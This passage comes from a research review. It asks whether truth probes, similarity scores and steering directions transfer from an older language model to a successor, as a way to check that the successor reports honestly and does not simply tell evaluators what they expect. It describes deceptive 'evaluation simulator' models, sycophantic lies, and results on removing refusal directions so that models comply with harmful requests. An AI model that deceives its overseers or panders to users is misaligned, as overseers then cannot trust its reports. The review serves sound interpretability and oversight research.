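The question of global convergence is also open again, because the trend can depend on how similarity is measured. In some model families, the chance level of CKA grows with model size at least as fast as CKA itself, so calibrating the best match over all layers can erase or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. But when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, prepared as Huh and colleagues had prepared them, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. At the middle layer of one family, normalising the activations differently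 turned upward trends in both CKA and mKNN into downward ones. These trends rest on only a few model sizes per family, so they can't settle whether the global layout converges.

Most of this dispute is about vision models and language models, which are a harder case than the code reviewers. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement between images and text is coarse. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 items to choose from, but 0.8% when there were 15 million. Given a picture of a car, the vision model could find another car in the same pose in the larger set, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car.

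Pairs of models that processed the same kind of data shared far more of their neighbours in the large collections, between 35% and 62%. Six language models from different families also agreed closely on how captions within a single category relate to one another, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues found that for small language models that differed only in their random seed, neighbour overlap hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 items to 16,384. A successor that is also a language model, perhaps trained on much of the same text, is therefore likely to share a good deal of the older model's concept geometry. This supports the first two steps of the argument for trusting the successor, at least for ordinary material such as captions.

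### Similar representations and different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares the similarity of models' representations with the models' answers. It covers 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of the numbers are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

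The paper divides each model's layers at the first point where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The average CKA between models is 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper interprets this to mean that models encode questions similarly but turn them into answers differently. This fits an earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that networks trained on different datasets develop similar early layers but not similar later ones.

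If this is right, the models are least alike in the layers closest to their reports. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures cover different layers.

Similarity was also a poor guide to whether two models would agree:

| Problems compared | Average CKA |
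|---|---|
| The two models give the same answer | 0.906 |
| The two models give different answers | 0.951 |
| Both models are right | 0.897 |
| Both models are wrong | 0.959 |

The models' representations were also more similar on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (CKA 0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. The paper suggests that few methods work for arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. For the other subjects, it proposes that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes their representations more alike. It found more diffuse attention on the problems that fewer models solved, but did not test whether this causes the similarity.

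None of these CKA scores is calibrated against shuffled data. The score expected by chance depends on how many problems each comparison includes and how varied they are, so the difference between 0.906 and 0.951 may have nothing to do with the models. The contrast between hard and easy problems is better supported, because it also appears in the mKNN scores (0.645 against 0.584), where the chance level is low.

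The paper also includes a baseline of untrained networks with random weights. Their average CKA with one another was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, so high scores can come from the architecture and the inputs alone. Training could push models apart in the directions that dominate CKA while giving them common concepts in directions that barely affect it, so the lower score doesn't mean that trained models share less knowledge than random ones.

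The last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A probe fitted to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the gain is small, although the probe beat that rate for 78 of the 91 pairs of models. Removing the probe's directions from each model's activations changed only 1.5% of answers, but this figure rests on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test, with eight models and 60 to 100 problems each, removing them changed 5.5% of answers.

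The paper concludes that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The evidence is weak. A probe that beats guessing by about three percentage points probably detects only a small part of the relevant information, and removing that part leaves the rest in place. The probe may also be detecting how hard a problem is. A model could lose all information about a problem's difficulty and still give the same answer, whether or not it believes that answer.

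### A proof for linear networks

A mathematical result avoids these measurement problems, at the price of a much simpler kind of network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no other operations. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second turns that into an output W₂h. If you multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse, the two changes cancel out, and the network gives the same output for every input:

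(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Suppose two unrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, have equal variance. One network represents them as (10x₁, x₂) and outputs the first number multiplied by 0.1. Another represents them as (x₁, 10x₂) and outputs the first number. Both always output x₁, yet the CKA between their representations is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function. CKA can also be high for networks that compute different functions. If a third network has the same representation as the second but outputs x₂, the CKA between those two is exactly 1, although their outputs are unrelated.

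Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that solves a given task in such a network. These solutions vary so much that they could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They also rearranged the representations of 1,024 images in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

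Braun and colleagues fitted linear maps from one network's hidden layer to another's and measured how much of the variation the maps explained. On average, the maps explained only slightly more when the two networks computed the same function. The fit depended more on whether each network also represented information its task didn't need. A good linear fit between two models is therefore weak evidence that they compute the same function.

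Real networks don't end up with representations shaped like elephants, and the paper offers an explanation. Some solutions stay accurate when small random errors are added to their weights. These solutions also have small representations and output weights, and for a given task they all share the same geometry. Other solutions can also perform well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs. If training favours solutions that tolerate errors in the weights, for example by penalising large weights, networks that learn the same task should resemble one another. *Contravariance Theory* similarly argues that minimal solutions to hard tasks align.

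This helps us infer that models computing the same function have the same representation, but trust in the successor depends on the reverse inference, that models with the same representation compute the same function. One network could store x₁ and output it, while another stores x₁ and outputs −x₁. Both are as economical as possible and have identical geometry, but they give opposite answers.

After pretraining, a language model may already represent both whether the code is safe and what the engineer would conclude, whichever one it reports. Its representations would be more help in telling an honest reviewer from an evaluation simulator if giving verdicts were its only task and it represented only what that task required. An honest reviewer would then represent only whether the code is safe, and an evaluation simulator only what the engineer would conclude.

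### Why a high score can miss the truth

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets linear CKA in terms of what linear readouts can decode from two models, which makes its relevance to honesty easier to judge. For each set of random target numbers, one per input, each model has a best linear readout of those numbers under a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is the average agreement between the two models' readouts over many such sets, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

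Truth is only one target, so an average over many targets can be high even if the models completely disagree about truth. Suppose a reviewer's strongest activation records which of two programming languages the code uses, as +10 or −10, and a weaker one records whether the code is safe, as +1 or −1. Another model has the same first activation, but its second records what the engineer would conclude, also as +1 or −1. If these three facts are unrelated in the test programs, CKA between the models is 0.9999, even though the other model has no information about safety.

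Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a particular question could instead compare the readouts for a single target. With safety as the target, the agreement in this example is 0, which reveals the problem. But researchers can run this test only on programs whose safety they already know, and the result may not hold for harder programs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that representations that support equally accurate probes on familiar data often differ widely on unfamiliar data.

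Even a perfect result for safety would only be about what the two models represent. Models A and B from the earlier example would pass, even though their reports differ.

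## Experiments that carry a truth probe from one model to another

Probe transfer directly tests whether two models disagree about truth, which a similarity score can miss. Researchers train a truth probe on one model, translate it into another model's activations and check whether it still separates true statements from false ones.

### How to translate a probe

Suppose the same input produces activations h_A in model A and h_B in model B, and that h_B ≈ Mh_A for some invertible matrix M. A truth probe on A has weights w and gives the score w · h_A. To get the same score from B's activations, replace h_A with M⁻¹h_B:

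w · h_A ≈ w · (M⁻¹h_B) = (M⁻ᵀw) · h_B

The translated probe therefore has the weights M⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M times w.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs, then observe how its output changes. Steering directions translate by a different rule, in which adding d to A's activations corresponds to adding Md to B's.

The two rules agree when M is a rotation, as in the code-review example. Otherwise, using the wrong one can ruin a probe. Suppose A's state is still (t, e), where t is the truth about the code and e is the engineer's conclusion, but B's state is now (t + 2e, e). A's truth probe, (1, 0), becomes (1, −2), which computes (t + 2e) − 2e = t. The steering rule would instead give (1, 0), which computes t + 2e. When the engineer is wrong, this has the same sign as e, so the probe would give her conclusion instead of the truth.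 The probe's weights are also the wrong vector for steering, because adding (1, −2) to B's state raises t by 5 and lowers e by 2.

Real models usually have different numbers of activations, so M has no inverse. Researchers then fit a second map from B's activations to A's and use its transpose in place of M⁻ᵀ.

To fit either map, they run the same texts through both models. As before, some of the programs must fool the engineer, because otherwise several maps would fit equally well. Nobody needs to know which programs those are, because the fit uses only activations, not labels.

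The original probe does need labels, including labels for programs that the engineer misjudges. A probe trained only on programs that the engineer judges correctly may read t, e or a mixture of the two. A perfect translation would carry that ambiguity into B.

If the translated probe works, B encodes the content in a form that a linear probe can read. But the procedure doesn't test how B produces its answers. In the original toy example, the translated probe was right about the 20 programs that B misreported.

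### Transfer between unrelated models

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) translated both probes and steering directions between three models from different companies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. They built the truth probes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with each answer labelled true or false.

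For steering, they measured how much a direction raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. Strong steering can disrupt a model in other ways, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The table shows how well the translated directions worked, as a share of what the receiving model's own directions achieved. For probes, this share is calculated from how far the AUROC exceeds 0.5.

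| From → to | Probing | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% |

The models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, so the translated ones scored roughly 0.87 to 0.92. Using the right rule mattered most for Gemma. The probes Sadeghi and Becker translated into it with the steering rule kept only 10% of the above-chance performance.

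The lower steering figures suggest that these models are more alike in how truth can be read from them than in how their answers can be changed. Part of the gap may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–26% on the TruthfulQA material. The two columns also measure different things, and AUROC has a ceiling that makes probes look better. On a scale without that ceiling, probes still kept a larger share than steering in all six pairs.

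Within a single model, too, a direction can track truth closely but have little influence on what the model outputs. Llama's best truth probe had only 21% of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. In Gemma, that simpler direction steered answers well even though it was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested more models with less data. They used six models from four families, which gave 30 ordered pairs, and fitted each map on 600 unlabelled sentences. The maps were essentially rotations. Difference-of-averages probes for TruthfulQA reached a median AUROC of about 0.81 after being mapped to another model, compared with 0.87 for the receiving model's own probes.

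More flexible maps predicted the other model's activations better but carried the probes worse. With ridge regression, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.60 to 0.71, while the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 0.74. Alpman and Altun attribute this to flexible maps concentrating on the directions that vary most in ordinary text and shrinking the others. In their largest set of sentences, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97.3% of the variation, yet about a fifth of the TruthfulQA probe lay outside them. A map can therefore predict activations well overall and still lose part of the truth signal. The size of this effect is unclear, since rotations and regression maps carried truth probes about equally well in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

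Both papers test truth only on TruthfulQA, so their results are less general than they look. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets, even within the same model. The distinction that transferred between models may have been between popular misconceptions and their corrections, rather than between truth and falsehood in general.

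A successor is often larger than the model it replaces. A linear map from a smaller model can reach only as many independent directions as the smaller model has, so some of what the successor represents may have no counterpart in the smaller model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. The vectors were meant to make the model reply in another language. For some languages they worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors, and for others they hardly worked at all. The results were more uniform in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which moved steering vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. Most had effects similar to those of the original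 vectors.

### Probes for what a model does

The truth of a statement doesn't depend on which model reads it. Alpman and Altun also tried to transfer a probe for something that does depend on the model, namely sycophancy. In each prompt, a user stated a view, and the label recorded whether the model changed its answer to match. Logistic regression probes had an AUROC of 0.82 when trained on the model they were predicting, but only 0.62 when translated from another model. Difference-of-averages probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. (*Rift* (2026) reports that lie detectors can also transfer between model families.)

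A drop like this has two possible causes. The translation might lose information, or the two models might simply give in to different users. To separate them, Alpman and Altun left each probe in its original model and scored it against the other model's behaviour. On prompts where the user's view went against what both models would otherwise have answered, the difference-of-averages probe gave these results:

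| Activations | Behaviour to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| original model | original model's | 0.913 |
| original model | other model's | 0.800 |
| other model, after translation | other model's | 0.798 |

Nearly all of the loss appeared before translation. The probe transferred almost intact, but the models agreed on whether to give in on only 70% of these prompts.

This bears on step 4 of the argument for trusting the successor, because a sycophantic model's answers follow the user. It shows in real models that a signal can survive translation while the behaviour it predicts changes, but the evidence covers only 32 claims and four models. Logistic regression probes lost about as much from translation as from the difference in behaviour. When Alpman and Altun used all 300 test prompts, translation also accounted for most of the difference-of-averages probe's smaller loss.

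### From a base model to its post-trained versions

When developers make a successor by post-training the older model, researchers may not need to fit a map. Post-training starts from the older model's weights, so each activation may keep much the same meaning. If so, researchers can apply the old probe unchanged, which amounts to setting M to the identity matrix.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the base model, which has had only pretraining, with two post-trained versions. One was Meta's instruct model, the finished assistant. The other had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies but no later stage.

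Their statements were short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In each model, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, using the twelfth layer and the last position in the input. They did this with five datasets at a time and tested the resulting truth direction on a sixth. On the instruct model, they found:

| Statements about | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
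|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe was more accurate than the instruct model's own probe on three of the six datasets, and at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate on the others. Results were similar for the SFT model and for a base and instruct pair from another family, Mistral-7B.

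The wording of the statements probably doesn't explain this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers trained on the words alone scored close to chance on most datasets of this kind. In one test, a words-only classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish words, while activation probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 in two Llama 2 models.

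A truth direction can survive further fine-tuning too. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models in a fine-tuning study. The direction's AUROC on 200 new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96.

### What the steering result establishes

Du and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative than their probe accuracies. They added the truth direction to make a model call false statements true, and subtracted it to make the model call true statements false. The steering effect is the fraction of the possible change they achieved. Suppose that, for a false statement, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" starts at −0.9. It can rise by at most 1.9, to 1, so if steering raises it by 1.71, to 0.81, the effect is 1.71/1.9 = 0.9.

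Shifting the instruct model's activations along either its own truth direction or the base model's made it switch from calling "The city of Paris is in France" true to calling it false, with a probability that rounds to 1. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, but these directions affected the model's answers. The base direction worked about as well as the instruct model's own, so in this family, post-training preserved both the direction and its ability to affect TRUE and FALSE labels.

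The experiment does not test the model's own reporting disposition, though, because the prompt already sets up the task. Before each statement, the model saw four worked examples, two true statements labelled TRUE and two false ones labelled FALSE. It could then continue the pattern. This doesn't reveal whether the model would volunteer what it believed in an ordinary conversation, or when a rater preferred a different answer. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the examples were also present when Du and colleagues computed the direction. Its appendix says that they weren't.)

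Steering on simple statements also can't distinguish a model that reports the truth from an evaluation simulator, because few evaluators are wrong about, say, which country Paris is in. The same problem arises with A's state, (t, e), if researchers compute a truth direction from programs that the engineer judges correctly. The average state is (1, 1) for safe programs and (−1, −1) for unsafe ones, so the direction is (2, 2). Subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), which reverses both t and e. A model that reports the truth and an evaluation simulator with the same state would therefore both change their answers. Steering on such statements also doesn't show whether the direction carries the model's belief, which needs separate tests.

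### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment on refusal and got a different result. To find a refusal direction, they subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. Adding this direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model comply with harmful ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

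| Requests | Intervention | SFT model refuses | Instruct model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | none | 1% | 0% |
| harmless | add own direction | 100% | 100% |
| harmless | add base direction | 85% | 8% |
| harmful | none | 99% | 98% |
| harmful | remove own direction | 79% | 1% |
| harmful | remove base direction | 99% | 95% |

In the instruct model, the base direction had little effect either way. The exception is the SFT model, which refused 85% of harmless requests when Du and colleagues added the base direction, compared with 59% for the base model itself. They suggest that the SFT model may be easier to push into refusing, and that the preference training used for the instruct model may have reduced this tendency. But the SFT model is a separate version of the base model, fine-tuned on the public Tulu 3 dataset, rather than an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model, so the comparison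 can't isolate the effect of preference training.

In the SFT experiment, adding the base direction triggered refusals, but removing it left the refusal rate for harmful requests at 99%. Adding a direction can therefore produce a behaviour that doesn't depend on that direction. Du and colleagues added and subtracted the truth direction but did not remove it, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model depends on it to label statements correctly.

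Results from two other families mostly support the finding that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to instruct models. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse 75% of harmless requests, compared with 9% for the base model's direction. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the figures were 68% and 27%. But removing the base direction from the Qwen chat model cut its refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, while removing its own direction cut them to 4%. This looks more like a partial success than the failed transfer Du and colleagues consider it to be.

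For the code reviewers, the contrast between truth and refusal is a warning about step 5. Post-training left the truth direction almost unchanged but altered a direction that controls how the model responds to requests. Engineers who checked only the truth direction would have missed that change. A model's other dispositions can therefore change even when its truth direction is stable. This doesn't show that post-training makes models less honest, because refusing a request is not the same as misreporting a belief.

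### Inherited attention heads

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inheritance in smaller components called attention heads. Each layer of a language model contains these heads, which move information from one position in the input to another. Choi and colleagues gave models a context (a passage of text or an image), a question and an answer. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell whether the answer was truthful or made up, and called the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score.

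They then compared the scores of corresponding heads in different models. Developers have extended the language models Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to handle images, and within each family, the scores of the original model and its descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When Choi and colleagues probed Vicuna and its descendants with different datasets, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

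The likely explanation is that descendants keep most of the original weights. The attention weights of Vicuna and its descendants differed by about 0.03 on average, compared with 1.01 for Vicuna and Mistral. Choi and colleagues also used the scores to strengthen the output of high-scoring heads, which reduced made-up answers. Scores from the original model worked about as well in its descendants as the descendants' own scores.

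The near-zero correlation with Mistral doesn't mean that unrelated models lack such heads, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The fifth head in one model need not match the fifth in another. A fitted map can account for this reordering, which may be why truth probes transfer between families even though these scores barely correlate.

Inheritance of this kind should make it easier to translate from an older model to a successor fine-tuned from it. But the Truth Score measures whether a head's output reflects support from the context, which is not the same as belief. If the code reviewer receives a document stating that a dangerous program is safe, a head could score highly by marking "safe" as the answer the document supports, whether or not the model believes the program is safe.

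## Tests of which internal state works as a belief

A truth probe on the successor's internal states can separate true statements from false ones without detecting what the successor believes. A language model learns from text by people who are often wrong, so to predict that text well it has to track what people think as well as what is true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a model of internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs associated with political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people.

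The sentence "A goldfish forgets everything within a few seconds" is false, but suppose most people believe it. The model might have to continue a fish biologist's lecture, or predict how a quizmaster whose answer card contains the myth will mark a contestant.

| Question about the sentence | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it so? | no |
| Do most people think so? | yes |
| Would this speaker, the biologist, say so? | no |
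| Would this evaluator, the quizmaster, accept it? | yes |

Only the third answer changes if a child who believes the myth replaces the biologist, and only the fourth changes if someone corrects the quizmaster's card. For "Paris is in France", all four answers are yes, so a probe trained on such statements could be detecting any of the four.

### Four standards for a belief

You can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they choose happens. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not be motivated by it. But researchers can inspect and alter its internal states, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting such a state as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies the standards to a truth probe translated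 from the older code reviewer into the successor.

| Standard | What it requires | Test on the successor | Could a probe for the engineer's conclusion pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Compare the probe's readings with the facts for programs of known safety | Yes, if she judges those programs correctly |
| Coherence | Readings obey logic and don't depend on wording | Check that "safe" and "not safe" get opposite readings | Yes, if her conclusions are consistent |
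| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across subjects | Use the same probe on web servers and payment systems | Yes, if the model tracks her conclusions on both |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one relies on a belief | Alter the state and see what the model does differently | Only if the model acts on her conclusion |

The translated probe can therefore meet the first three standards without any evidence that the model uses the representation. Those standards rule out bad candidates but leave several good ones. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being "true and believed by most Westerners".

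In their example of use, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that representation.

The result of a test can depend on which behaviour researchers observe. Model B, the evaluation simulator from the toy example, reports the engineer's conclusion, e, even though it also represents the truth, t. If researchers altered e and watched only B's verdicts, the verdicts would change, and the researchers might take e for B's belief and call B honest. But suppose B also has to choose which programs to run, and loses points when one corrupts its data. If altering t changes those choices and altering e doesn't, B relies on t when its score depends on the code, and its verdicts misreport what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein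 note that accurate beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as an honest one. They also concede that no comprehensive test of use exists, because nobody knows in enough detail how a language model turns its beliefs, if it has any, into text.

### A search for truth that found Alice's opinion

An early method relied on coherence alone. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without any true or false labels. The method takes a question, attaches "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and trains a probe to give each copy a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. For each question, the loss is:

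(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. The paper's premise was that few features of a language model other than truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. When it does, the probe sets p₊, its probability that "yes" is the right answer, to 1 and p₋, its probability for "no", to 0. When it doesn't, the probe reverses them. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

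In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each review came with a randomly chosen opinion from her, positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompts ended with a random word instead, either "Banana" or "Shed", the methods classified sentiment no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart. Probes trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the model's internal state did contain that information.

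As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion as such. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. In a few worked examples, Alice sorts texts by topic but always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gives no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still predicted her wrong answers about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

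A translated truth probe is derived from labels, so it is less likely to track a distracting word instead of truth. But the labels record what people know, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows.

### Negated statements

Probes trained on labelled data have also failed tests of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing an earlier set of probes on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a dataset of common facts, adding negations cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

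*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that this kind of failure depends on the layer. The study trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe would do this if it responded to the association between Paris and France but not to the word "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

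Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation was explained by a direction that flips when a statement is negated and by one that doesn't. At layer 7 the first explained about 38% and the second about 10%, and at layer 12 each explained about 33%. Du and colleagues took their truth direction from around layer 12 of the same model, where a direction fitted only to affirmative statements could mix the two.

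Larger models do better on negation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above chance level (0.5) counted as a success. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B model at layer 12, so some of its failures may reflect the choice of layer. The failure on negation looks like a limitation of early layers and weaker models, and a capable successor may well pass this test.

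### Truth across different subjects

Uniformity is harder to establish, because probes can appear to meet it by picking up cues in the text. On statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the words-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* reached 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's success there is uninformative. But a words-only classifier trained on those comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the published activation probes reached 0.97. Wording can't explain the activation probes' transfer, though common opinion still could, because people who know Spanish agree with the labels.

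A probe that works on simple facts may fail on problems that take several steps. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, but the code reviewers could have the same problem, because judging a program usually takes many steps. The truth direction can also change with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original one in much of the network.

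In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a wider range of truths, using statements that were true by definition, observation or logic, within a work of fiction, or by ordinary ethical standards. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes were nearly useless on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user who claimed expertise had stated a different answer. A lie was a case in which the model switched to the user's answer. (This assumes that the first answer was what the model still believed, whereas an expert's opinion could also have changed its mind.)

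The probes did no better in a second test, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Because the user then expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe for plain truth would score near 0 on these labels and a probe for what the user expected would score near 1, so a score near 0.5 fits neither kind of probe.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Joint training also helped in *The Confidence Manifold*, where it raised the AUROC on unseen question sets from near chance to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions that range from one that works in every domain to others that work in only one.

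But a direction can separate true from false statements in every domain without corresponding to a single state that the model uses in all of them. Suppose a model has three separate activations for the truth about cities, numbers and code. Each is +1 for true statements in its own domain, −1 for false ones, and 0 for statements in the other domains. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) adds the three activations and so classifies every statement correctly, although the model has no general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

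The angle between two truth directions is also a poor measure of whether they classify statements the same way. The weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, but if the second activation is always 0, they classify every statement identically. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

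They also found that post-training had changed how the directions relate. In the base versions of a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Du and colleagues found that post-training preserved the truth direction, but they tested plain facts, where the user's opinion plays no part. For the code reviewers, the most important cases are those where the truth conflicts with someone's opinion, and the older model's probe may be least reliable in those cases.

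### Evidence that models use these directions

Ying and colleagues tested use by adding truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of correct to wrong probability by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the sycophancy data used to construct the general direction may have worsened its result, since the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more. Still, the general direction did badly on use, although it best met the uniformity standard.

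The steering experiment in *The Confidence Manifold* had a clearer effect. Shifting Qwen2-7B's activations from one end of a correctness direction to the other reduced its error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% to 52%, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the direction influences the model's answers. The paper also erased the direction from several models' activations, after which probes could no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but this doesn't show that the models needed the direction to answer.

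In the same paper, a probe on Qwen2-7B separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of 0.94, but the model's own estimates of whether the answers were true scored only 0.64. On three ordinary question sets, the model's estimates were about as good as a classifier based on its activations. One explanation is that the model knows the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA are wrong and endorses them anyway. The paper favors another, that the model's output reflects its belief and the probe detects correctness. If that is right, the internal state the probe reads is not the model's belief, even though it is the more accurate guide to the truth, and a model that endorses a misconception may be reporting honestly.

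### One number behind sixteen answers

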